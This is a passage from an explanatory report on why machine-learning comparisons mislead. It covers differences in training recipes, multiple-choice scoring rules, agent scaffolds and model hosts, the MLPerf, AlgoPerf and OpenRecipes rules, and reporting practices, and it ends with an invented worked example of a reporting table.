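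This explanation is plausible, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways. On larger models, Semenov and colleagues used batches of 1 million tokens, closer to those of Wen and colleagues, but learning rates of only 0.001 to 0.002. Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 generally worked better on models of 520 million parameters, and they tuned Muon's learning rate separately for different parts of the network. An experiment that changed only the batch size and retuned each optimiser would show how much of the disagreement batch size explains.

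It is uncertain whether the gains last in much larger models. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but that is almost six times the size of their largest model. Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, was trained with a variant of Muon, which shows that the method can work at large scale but not that AdamW would have done worse.

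### The starting configuration and the cost

Whether a training choice appears to help can depend on the other settings. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalising the targets of the value network, which predicts future rewards, greatly improved results on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but hurt them on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues had found that a form of the same technique helped on Walker2d. The results may differ because Andrychowicz and colleagues had switched off the clipping of the value network's predictions, which the standard PPO code includes. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

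Tuning one hyperparameter at a time can miss better combinations, because the search stops when no single change helps. Suppose a larger batch and a higher learning rate each make the results worse, but together make them better. The search will reject each change and never try both together. Starting each optimiser from its own recommended settings makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

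More thorough searches are affordable only for small models. Andrychowicz and colleagues could train 250,000 agents because each was a small network that took only one or two million steps in a simulator. Hundal and colleagues needed about 10,000 GPU-hours to compare libraries. For a language model, testing four new values for each of an optimiser's eight hyperparameters, one at a time, would take 32 runs. Allen-Zhu's cost for a model with 8 billion parameters was about $100,000 per run, so the 32 runs would cost about $3.2 million.

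## Evaluation software and agent scaffolds for finished models

Most people who compare language models can't afford to train them, so they test finished ones. The weights are fixed, but each evaluator still chooses the prompt, the sampling settings, the rule for finding the answer in the model's text, the tools and time limits, and the company that hosts the model. These choices can change scores far more than the numerical variation between repeated answers does.

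Two kinds of software contain most of the choices. An evaluation harness feeds test questions to a model and scores its answers. An agent scaffold gives a model prompts, tools and memory as it works through a task in many steps. Many developers also call the scaffold a harness.

### Scoring a multiple-choice question

Each question in the MMLU knowledge test has four options. One question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct option is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", and option C is "via hexokinase". Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the next token after the prompt:

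"Glucose" 0.40, A 0.25, C 0.15, B 0.10, D 0.05

An evaluator who compares only the four letters will pick A and mark the model right, but one who lets the model generate text will get "Glucose" and may mark it wrong because it is not one of the letters.

A third method compares the probabilities of the complete options, each with its letter and text. Suppose every further token has a probability of 0.5, and C has two further tokens while the other options have five:

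A: 0.25 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.008

C: 0.15 × 0.5² ≈ 0.038

C now scores highest because it is shorter. If the evaluator divides each answer's log probability by its number of tokens, A scores highest again. The same model is therefore right under two of the four rules.

Such differences caused a public dispute in 2023. Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models showed much lower MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA models than the LLaMA paper had reported. Hugging Face scored the same models with three programs in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

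| Model | Original MMLU code (letter probabilities) | Stanford's HELM (generated letter) | EleutherAI's harness (complete options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original code and trailed it by 3.9 with EleutherAI's. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring rule may not explain the entire change. The first two methods gave similar results, probably because five solved examples in every prompt showed the model how to answer. EleutherAI's program was later updated to match the original.

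The first two methods can disagree much more for models trained to hold conversations. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked four such models to answer with a single letter, without giving them solved examples. Gemma-7B usually began its reply with the word "Answer", so the letter probabilities at the first token did not reliably predict the answer it then wrote. Scoring its text instead of its first-token probabilities raised its score from 30.2% to 50.8% and moved it from last place to second. Mistral-7B usually began with the letter, and its scores by the two methods were almost equal (53.2% by first-token probability and 53.6% by text).

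Reasoning models cause a different problem, because they write long texts that may mention several answers. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied several extraction rules to the outputs of five models. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% under a rule that accepted only a few exact phrases and 89.6% under a rule that recognised more. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored higher under the second rule, at 91.9%.

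Jo and colleagues propose showing the model its own reasoning and asking it to restate its answer. With this method, Qwen3-32B scored 95.0% and Qwen3-8B 91.1%. They count it in the method's favor that larger models now rank higher, but this assumes that larger models are better, which the benchmark is supposed to test. Their human check is better evidence. In a sample of MMLU answers where the two methods disagreed, the restated answer matched the model's reasoning far more often than the extracted one did.

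### Prompts, interfaces and hosts

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, described these choices in a newsletter, using GPQA-Diamond as its main example. The benchmark is easy to implement because it has only 198 science questions with four options each. Yet four popular evaluation programs use different prompts, and their default temperatures, which control the randomness of the output, range from 0 to 1.

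When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. Developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores also match independent results. The exact prompt therefore seems to matter little for a modern reasoning model on a simple test.

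Other choices have larger effects. The table includes figures that Epoch AI collected from model developers. In tau-bench, a model acts as a customer-service agent and a second language model plays the customer.

| Choice | Benchmark | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Programming interface to the model | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 3%, according to OpenAI |
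| Programming interface to the model | tau-bench | 23 points, according to MiniMax |

The company that hosts an open model can also affect its score. Epoch AI ran several models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts and found that every model's score varied between hosts. Some hosts cut off answers early or returned empty ones. One host did not receive the requested level of reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

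These differences probably overstate the problem for careful evaluators, because Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after three retries as wrong answers, whereas it normally resolves such errors before publishing a score. Newer models had more trouble than established ones, so scores are least reliable soon after a release, when people are most interested in them.

### Seven benchmarks in one scaffold

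Agent benchmarks usually come with their own scaffolds, so a model's scores on two benchmarks may differ partly because of the software. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven benchmarks into one scaffold. They kept each benchmark's tasks and definition of success, but used the same format for all tool calls and set a limit of 20 steps. The table compares some of the results with the scores reported for the original software. The service tasks are from tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench, and the database tasks are from AgentBench.

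| Model | Task | Original score | Score in the common scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Airline service | 63.8% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Retail service | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Telecom service | 96.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Telecom service | 48.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Databases | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Llama-2-70B | Databases | 13.0% | 55.5% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 23.8, 35.5 and 11.1 points in the three service domains, while GPT-4.1-mini gained 20.4 in one of them. On the database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo's lead over Llama-2-70B narrowed from 23.7 points to 7.8. The original software required models to write their actions as text in a particular format. Zhu and colleagues found that much of GPT-3.5-Turbo's improvement came from fewer errors in parsing those actions.

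On the retail tasks of the older tau-bench, GPT-4o had led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0%, but in the common scaffold it trailed by 28.7% to 55.7%. GPT-4o is the newer and generally stronger model, so its lower score in the common scaffold probably reflects a poor fit with that scaffold more than its ability.

DeepSeek-V3.2 may have had a similar problem. Across the benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues attributed 37.8% of its failures to output that the software could not parse, 31.8% to faulty reasoning and 24.5% to the step limit. How the limit worked is unclear, since the model averaged 34.6 steps on the telecom tasks. Zhu and colleagues took the original scores from earlier reports, so differences in the hosted model or its settings may account for some of the changes.

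In one comparison that kept the scaffold the same, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 24.5% of a benchmark's questions when it searched the live web and 59.0% when it used stored copies of the relevant pages. Some live pages had disappeared or blocked automated visitors. But the stored collection was also cleaner and contained the official reference sources, so the 34.5-point gain reflects more than the unreliability of the web.

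### Results on current models

Scaffolds still matter for the strongest models of late 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

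| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort shifts the score by up to 45 points in the standard scaffold but by about 3 in the Provider Adapter.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

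Rankings of models from different companies can also change with the scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested a Claude model and a GPT model on the 63 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4. Claude solved 57.1% and GPT 49.2% in the OpenHands scaffold, but Claude solved 30.2% and GPT 60.3% in the PI scaffold. Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks and could be luck. The 38-point shift in the gap between the models is much harder to attribute to chance, because it is about three times its standard error if the results are independent.

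Models also differ in how sensitive they are to the scaffold. *PLE* (2026), an engineering benchmark, reports three runs of most models in each of seven scaffolds. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 47.3% and 50.6%, while Gemini 4 Argon scored between 31.1% and 43.2%. Argon led the older Claude Opus 5 by 2.4 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, but trailed it by 10.8 points in OpenHands.

Other experiments found little difference on average. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three coding scaffolds on seven models. On a set of hard tasks, the scaffolds' average scores were within 1.5 points of each other, and each scaffold was the best for two models. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points between three scaffolds, most of which could be due to chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of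 up to 40, so scaffolds with similar scores can have very different costs.

These results are compatible with the large effects found elsewhere. A scaffold that helps some models and hurts others can have an average effect near zero. The coding scaffolds may also be more alike than the two in ARC-AGI-3, one of which discards the model's reasoning. Small tests can also exaggerate the differences between scaffolds. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on 15 tasks, but merely repeating another model's run moved that model's score by 0.133.

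Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how far a ranking of models would persist with other tasks and scaffolds. They express this as a reliability between 0 and 1:

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n_T + V_MS/n_S + V_R/(n_T n_S))

V_M is the variance that comes from lasting differences between models. V_MT measures how much the models' relative performance depends on the task, V_MS measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and V_R is the remaining variance. The evaluator uses n_T tasks and n_S scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the V_MT and V_R terms of the denominator but leaves V_MS/n_S unchanged.

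On nine benchmarks, rankings of model-scaffold combinations had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, but rankings of the models themselves had a reliability of only 0.148 to 0.841. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

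### A common scaffold or the developer's own

Evaluators disagree about which scaffold to use. Using the same scaffold for every model removes one difference between the models and prevents developers from adjusting the software until their own model does well on the test. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general AI should be able to solve its games through a minimal interface that is the same for everyone.

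OpenAI objects that such an interface can handicap a model built to work differently. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the standard scaffold deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from long games. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and its products also keep it. With the reasoning retained and long histories summarised, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the main point.

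*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the scaffold often matters more than the model when strong models do long tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a common scaffold, and one of the six, Claude Opus 4.5, gained 9.5 points when it ran in Claude Code instead. But the six models were chosen because they were all near the top, which makes the differences between them small. The near-zero averages in *What Does a Harness Buy?* also count against treating the claim as a general rule.

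A developer's own scaffold is the right choice for measuring a product, because customers will use the model that way, but the model doesn't always perform best in it. In *PLE*, Gemini 4 Argon scored higher in Claude Code than in Google's Antigravity. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 coding tasks, each in its developer's scaffold and in a neutral one. Opus scored 1.25 points lower in its developer's scaffold than in the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

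The choice of scaffold therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare systems or the models inside them. Testing models in one common scaffold shows only how they rank in that scaffold, and the order can reverse in another, as it did on Terminal-Bench 4 and in *PLE*.

### Why training differences stay hidden

Changing the scaffold around a finished model can show how much the scaffold affects its score, but not how its training affected that score. Even when two finished models are evaluated with identical software, the gap between their scores reflects all their other differences.

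The same limit applies to explanations of why a scaffold suits a model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Llama-2-70B often failed because it had no training in calling tools, and OpenAI attributes Sol's low score partly to a mismatch with how it was trained. Both explanations are plausible, but neither experiment varied the training. To test OpenAI's explanation, researchers would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in whether they kept their earlier reasoning, and run each in both scaffolds.

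## Remedies and the evidence for them

Testing a finished model can't reveal everything that happened in training, so most remedies apply earlier. Researchers can share code, agree on training rules, or report enough detail for readers to spot the remaining differences.

### Matching implementations

Running every model in one codebase largely removes differences in data handling, numerical routines and measurement. Liao and colleagues built such a framework for one family of graph neural networks. If the models already exist as separate programs, researchers can instead edit the programs until they match.

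In 2018, Zhu and colleagues matched implementations of the same model for *TBD*, a set of eight models for studying training speed in TensorFlow, MXNet and CNTK. They first replaced hard-coded hyperparameters so that all implementations of a model used the same values. They then made sure that the layers had the same types, sizes and connections. Finally, they matched the main properties of the training algorithm, which mattered for Faster R-CNN because this object detector can share its internal weights in four different ways during training.

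To check the result, they trained five of the models and compared the scores with published ones. The two image classifiers reached 75–80% on ImageNet, in line with the literature. This check would reveal a broken program, but it is too coarse to detect a difference of one or two points.

The frameworks could still differ in speed after matching. Faster R-CNN processed 2.3 images per second in both TensorFlow and MXNet, but a translation model processed 365 samples per second in TensorFlow and 229 in MXNet. Part of this gap came from memory use, because TensorFlow could fit batches of 128 on the 8 GB GPU and MXNet only 64. Doubling the batch to 128 had raised TensorFlow's throughput by 25%, so with batches of 64 it would have processed about 292 samples per second, still 28% more than MXNet.

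The work is laborious. Only four of the eight models had implementations in more than one framework, and Zhu and colleagues did not write the missing ones because they considered doing so too complex.

Training programs for large language models have many more settings, some with hidden effects. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which an AI agent speeds up training programs by changing their configuration. One flag that appears to affect only how GPUs exchange gradients also turns off 32-bit gradient accumulation. The system therefore compares the values the program actually uses, not the flags as written, and refuses changes known to alter training. It also rejects a configuration if the loss at the first training step differs from the original's by more than 5%.

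Fan and colleagues tested these two checks on runs whose correct verdict they knew in advance.

| Type of run | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Legitimate changes and repeats | 460 of 460 |
| Faulty settings | 29 of 29 |
| Code faults that disrupt predictions | 5 of 5 |
| Other code faults, mostly in the weight updates | 0 of 9 |

The program calculates the first loss before it updates any weights, so a fault in the updates can't affect that loss. Fan and colleagues also trained one faster configuration for 1,000 steps and found that its loss stayed within the usual variation between runs. This is reassuring for that configuration, but such long checks take too much computation to run on every candidate.

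### MLPerf's competition rules

MLCommons, an industry consortium with over 125 members, runs MLPerf Training, a recurring competition to train a given model as fast as possible. Its *Benchmark Suite Results* lists a dataset, a quality target and a reference implementation for each benchmark. For R-GAT, a graph network, the target is 72% accuracy.

In the closed division, entrants may rewrite the reference program for their own hardware but must keep its model. Dell Technologies, an entrant, says the preprocessing and training method must also match the reference. Entrants may change some hyperparameters. In one language-model benchmark from round 5.1, they could adjust the batch size, learning rate and warm-up length, according to AMD, another entrant.

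The clock runs until the model reaches the target:

time to target = examples needed to reach the target / examples processed per second

Throughput alone (the number of examples processed per second) would be easy to manipulate, as Dell Technologies points out, because larger batches raise it. If a larger batch raises throughput by 25% but the model then needs 40% more examples, training takes 12% longer (1.4 / 1.25 = 1.12).

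Entrants repeat each benchmark a set number of times, and the official result is the average after dropping the fastest and slowest runs. MLCommons also scales up the time of entries that reach the target in fewer epochs than the reference implementation with the same hyperparameters. For example, if the reference needs 40 epochs and an entry finishes in 36 epochs and 18 minutes, its adjusted time is 20 minutes. An entrant therefore gains little from lucky seeds or from a hidden improvement to the training algorithm.

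MLCommons estimates that chance still shifts results by very roughly 2.5% in either direction for image benchmarks and 5% for the others, so smaller gaps should count as ties. Its submission rules also cover source code, logs, compliance tests and review, and it sometimes changes or invalidates results after publication.

The open division permits a different model or training method. In 2022, the software company MosaicML trained an image classifier in 23.8 minutes in the open division, while NVIDIA's closed entry took 28.7 minutes on the same hardware. The 17% reduction could come from MosaicML's training methods or from other differences between the two programs. MosaicML also entered a ResNet-50 with standard hyperparameters, which is a better baseline for its methods because the company supplied both entries.

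### What MLPerf results can show

The closed division compares systems, meaning hardware together with the software that runs on it. Every entrant trains the same model, so the results can't be used to compare architectures. They also don't isolate the effect of the hardware, because the software differs too. In round 6.0, published in June 2026, for example, entrants used several methods of training with 4-bit numbers. MLCommons (2026) regards the accuracy threshold as the safeguard, since a fast format that spoils the training will not reach the target.

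The latest round, 6.1, shows why the number of chips matters. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its new Vera Rubin system delivered 1.4 to 2 times as much performance per GPU as its older GB300 system on the seven benchmarks. These gaps are far larger than the variation between runs. But the older system set the fastest time on DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, because NVIDIA entered it with 10,240 GPUs. Vera Rubin's twofold advantage on that benchmark comes from a comparison at 1,024 GPUs.

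MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares results to disclose differences in version, division and chip count, among other things. They also forbid comparing MLPerf results with figures produced outside the MLPerf rules.

Training the largest models to full quality would be too expensive for a recurring competition. The language-model benchmark that AMD describes covers only an early part of training, when the model improves quickly. For the smaller GPT-OSS 20B benchmark, MLCommons also chose a short portion of the full run, so that organisations with a single eight-GPU machine could take part. A system that is fast in this portion is probably fast later too, since the later steps do much the same computation. But an early target would be a poor test of training algorithms, because the algorithm with the lower loss early in training can have the higher loss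 later.

### AlgoPerf's tuning rules

AlgoPerf, another MLCommons competition, compares training algorithms. It fixes the hardware, models and datasets, and measures how long each algorithm takes to reach a target on each of several workloads. In one workload, a transformer must reach a translation score of 30.85 within 48,151 seconds, or about 13 hours.

AlgoPerf controls unequal tuning with two sets of rules.

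| | External tuning | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per workload | 5 | 1 |
| Hyperparameters | From one search space for all workloads | Set in advance or by the algorithm itself |
| Result that counts | The fastest trial | The only trial |
| Time spent on tuning | Not counted | Counted as training time |

The single search space prevents entrants from secretly tuning an algorithm for each workload beforehand. External tuning suits a laboratory that can run five trials in parallel, and self-tuning suits someone with only one machine.

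To combine results across workloads, the organisers divide each submission's time on a workload by the fastest time any submission achieved on it. A submission scores well if it stays close to the fastest on most workloads, so its score depends partly on which other submissions are entered.

In the first AlgoPerf competition, Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning and Schedule-Free AdamW won under self-tuning. Shampoo is matrix-based, like the fastest optimisers in Wen and colleagues' experiments. It won even though AlgoPerf measures elapsed time, which counts the longer steps of such optimisers against them.

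The result holds for five trials, and another algorithm might win with fifty. It may not carry over to much larger models, since Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of matrix-based optimisers shrank as models grew. Software could also affect the times, because entrants could use either JAX or PyTorch. MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* notes that the submissions and training logs are public, so outsiders can look for such effects.

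### OpenRecipes

OpenRecipes is a public leaderboard that Fan and colleagues released with ATTUNE. It compares the speed of training configurations, such as different ways of dividing a model among GPUs. At release it had more than 60 entries from ATTUNE's tuning runs, covering more than 20 models. Other teams can submit their own entries.

The current protocol fixes the length of the training examples at 8,192 tokens, the batch size at 128 and the precision at BF16. It measures throughput over steps 5 to 19 of a 20-step run, which leaves out the slow start. Each entry lists the tokens processed per second per GPU, the cost per million tokens, and the exact settings and software versions. Entrants may change only settings that do not alter the underlying calculation.

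A common protocol is useful because published speeds depend heavily on the surrounding software. When Fan and colleagues moved two vendor configurations to their own software, throughput was 58–60% of what the vendors had published. About 30% of the extra time came from work that the new framework did between training steps. A table that combined the vendors' figures with the new ones would therefore show speeds that differ by a factor of about 1.7 for nominally the same configuration.

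Every entry must also pass a convergence check, which compares its loss curve with that of the configuration it came from. The check seems unreliable for at least one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, where it rejected 151 of 702 pairs of runs (22%) even though both runs in each pair had the same configuration. For this reason, when ATTUNE selects a configuration, Fan and colleagues report the check's result without requiring a pass. They still require a pass for OpenRecipes, so a correct submission could fail by chance. Repeating the original configuration several times and setting the threshold from the variation between those runs would reduce this problem.

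### Tuning budgets, baselines and repeated runs

Researchers can apply some of the same principles outside a competition. For example, they can tune each model separately with an equal budget and publish that budget. But the list of settings the search may change matters as much as the budget.

Fan and colleagues compared ATTUNE with four other automatic tuners on two language models, giving each tuner the same number of GPU-hours. One of these, OptiCo, can change only 11 settings. On GLM-4.5, ATTUNE raised throughput by 33.9% on average, while OptiCo never improved on the starting configuration. In a separate test on two smaller models, they restricted ATTUNE to OptiCo's 11 settings. This made ATTUNE do much worse on GLM-4.7-Flash, where the most useful change was not among the 11, but made little difference on Nemotron-3-Nano, where the most useful changes were among them.

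A paper should disclose the search space, the number of trials and the computation used. This takes little work if the researchers kept their logs. Giving the baseline the same search budget as the new model is harder, because it takes extra computation.

Strong baselines remove the advantage of competing against a badly tuned model. The gains from ATTUNE depended heavily on its starting point.

| Model | Starting configuration | Gain in throughput |
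|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | Written for another kind of training on twice as many GPUs | 164.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | Written for an older GPU | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Tuned by a vendor for the same hardware | 6.8% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Tuned by a vendor for the same hardware | 0% |

Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in more than their starting configurations. But a reader who saw only the MiniMax-M2 result would expect far too much from applying ATTUNE to a well-tuned program. Fan and colleagues reproduced the published results of four other NVIDIA configurations before trying to beat them. Three reproductions came within 2% of the published throughput and the fourth within 8%.

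Repeating runs and reporting intervals helps account for chance, but a few repeats may not be enough. ATTUNE's three attempts on GLM-4.5 gained 54.7%, 24.7% and 22.4%. Random search gained 7.8% on average, and its standard deviation of 13.5 implies that one attempt gained about 23% and the other two gained nothing. The p-value for the difference was 0.10. There are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, so even if every ATTUNE gain had exceeded every random-search gain, the p-value would have been 1/20, or 0.05. ATTUNE is probably better than random search on this model, but three attempts per method can't provide strong evidence of that.

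### Reporting accuracy, time and memory together

Reporting several cost measures together prevents researchers from choosing whichever one favors their model. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022), in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, show that a single measure can mislead. They replaced the large matrices in ResNet-50 with products of smaller ones, which greatly reduced the FLOPs but made the network slower because the GPU had to move more data and start more routines. Removing the normalisation layers saved much time but hardly any FLOPs.

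These experiments did not hold accuracy constant, so they don't show that either change improves the network. Ranking the ResNet-50 variants by the total size of the inputs and outputs of all operations gave roughly the right order of speed, but Bartoldson and colleagues still found this measure too inaccurate to replace measuring time directly.

Researchers can get comparable times by running the models they are comparing on the same machine. If they also report FLOPs and parameter counts, readers can roughly compare the models with those in other papers. Measuring time and peak memory takes little extra work when the training runs are already under way. Researchers need to report GPU memory and main memory separately.

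When a benchmark reports several measures, there may be no clear winner. MLPerf avoids this by setting a target quality and comparing only the time taken to reach it, but the choice of target can then decide the result. Suppose one model reaches 80% accuracy in 20 minutes and never exceeds 81%, while another takes 40 minutes to reach 80% but finishes at 82%. The first wins if the target is 80%, but only the second can reach a target of 81.5%. A plot of accuracy against training time shows both the first model's faster progress to 80% and the second's higher final accuracy.

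### Released configurations and checklists

Released code lets readers find differences that a paper leaves out, but it may not specify which software to install or how to prepare the data. Li, Dakkak and colleagues (2019), in *The Design and Implementation of a Scalable DL Benchmarking Platform*, proposed recording these details for a trained model in text files called manifests. In their example for ResNet-50 version 1.5, one manifest specifies the image size, the resizing method, the values to subtract from each colour channel and a checksum that identifies the exact weights, and a second describes the software.

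Such files remove confounds in preprocessing and software when someone tests a trained model. Li and colleagues used their platform to compare 37 models on four computer systems. The example lists the training dataset but not the optimiser or schedule, so it would not help separate an architecture's effect from that of its training recipe.

Audits suggest that releasing code, data and weights makes results easier to reproduce. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study of NeurIPS 2025 papers, AI agents reproduced results far more often when they had these materials. Some of this difference may arise because careful researchers share more and also produce results that are easier to reproduce. Released code can also contradict the paper, as Iversen and colleagues often found in papers from the same conference.

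Authors fill in reproducibility checklists to state whether their paper includes details such as hyperparameters, error bars and computing resources. The checklists take little effort and may remind authors of something they forgot. Raff found that papers with specified hyperparameters were easier to reproduce, which supports including that item but does not show that a checklist would lead authors to report them.

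NeurIPS requires a checklist with a question about computing resources, but most of the papers that Salunkhe and colleagues studied closely still did not directly state the computation needed for the main result. The checklist did not ensure complete reporting, though reporting might have been worse without it. To measure its effect, researchers would have to count the same details in papers from before and after its introduction, and preferably do the same for a similar conference that had no checklist. Without that second conference, a general trend towards better reporting could look like an effect of the checklist.

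### When standardisation causes problems

The main objection to common codebases and rules is that they can introduce their own errors. A shared framework may suit some methods better than others, as the slower results for the two vendor configurations suggest. Default settings can also persist long after they stop being appropriate, as GPT-3's learning rate for AdamW did in several optimiser papers.

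A shared codebase can spread a bug to everyone who uses it, so that their results agree with each other but are wrong. The cuDNN fault that Coakley and colleagues found had spread through a TensorFlow package. Fan and colleagues know of two defects in their own software that change the first training loss by 0.02% or less. Their check can only detect changes of about 5%, so they can exclude these defects only because they have already found them.

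Shared advice can also be wrong. ATTUNE's agent consults a catalogue of lessons from earlier tuning runs, and Fan and colleagues found that about a fifth of those lessons were false. On GLM-4.5, one attempt missed the best way to divide the model among GPUs because of a false lesson. People now review new lessons before they enter the catalogue.

Shared rules may also exclude methods that need a different pipeline. MLPerf's closed division does not allow new architectures, and Allen-Zhu had to change Mamba2 substantially to include it in his aligned comparison.

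These are good reasons not to rely only on a single controlled comparison, but a benchmark can have both a controlled track and an open track. In the controlled track, everyone uses the same pipeline, which makes it easier to see why one result is better. The open track lets each method use whatever it needs, which gives a better idea of its potential. If a new model wins only in the open track, its advantage may depend on its pipeline. A second, independent implementation would help detect shared bugs in either track.

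Even controlled comparisons need to allow some changes, because strict rules would favor whichever hardware the code was written for. The baseline category in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Benchmark Overview* is meant to test computers without changes to the benchmark code, but it allows different compiler options, most library substitutions, and limited code changes if a program would not otherwise run on the hardware.

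Running both tracks takes more compute, and researchers still have to choose a recipe for the controlled track. For two models, they could run the controlled comparison twice, once with each model's preferred recipe, as Wightman and colleagues did with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. If the ranking reverses, neither result is enough to show that one architecture is better.

### A worked reporting table

Suppose a paper introduces Model B, a graph network that combines information from neighbouring nodes in a new way. The paper reports an accuracy of 81.9%, compared with a published 80.1% for the older Model A. Other researchers then retrain both models. The figures below are invented, and the ± values are standard deviations across seeds.

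| Information | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Code and backend | Shared repository, PyTorch, sparse matrices | Same |
| Size | 4 layers, 0.9 million parameters | 4 layers, 1.1 million parameters |
| Differences besides the main idea | None | Extra normalisation layer |
| Data | Official split, 10,000 test nodes | Same |
| Search space | Learning rate, width, dropout | Same |
| Tuning budget | 50 trials, 25 GPU-hours | 50 trials, 60 GPU-hours |
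| Choice of settings and stopping point | Best validation accuracy | Same |
| Accuracy with a shared recipe, 10 seeds | 80.9% ± 0.5 | 81.2% ± 0.6 |
| Accuracy with separate tuning, 10 seeds | 81.2% ± 0.5 | 81.9% ± 0.6 |
| Training time on one H100 GPU | 30 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Peak GPU memory in training | 3.1 GB | 7.8 GB |
| Peak main memory in training | 6.0 GB | 6.4 GB |

A full report would also link to the exact version of the code, the configuration files and the results of every trial.

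With separate tuning, Model B leads by 0.7 points. The standard error of this difference is

√((0.5² + 0.6²) / 10) ≈ 0.25

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.2 points. The interval covers variation between seeds but not the choice of test nodes or the luck of the hyperparameter search. The published lead was 1.8 points, so about 39% of it remains, and the whole reduction comes from a better score for Model A. With the shared recipe, the lead is only 0.3 points and its interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so it could be due to chance.

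Model B takes 2.4 times as long to train as Model A and needs 2.5 times as much GPU memory. Both models had 50 search trials, so Model B's search used 2.4 times as much computation. With the same 60 GPU-hours, Model A could have had 120 trials, which would raise its expected best validation score by about 0.3 standard deviations if the trial scores are normally distributed.

Model B's extra normalisation layer could also explain its lead. To find out, the researchers would have to add the same layer to Model A, retune that model and repeat the ten runs.
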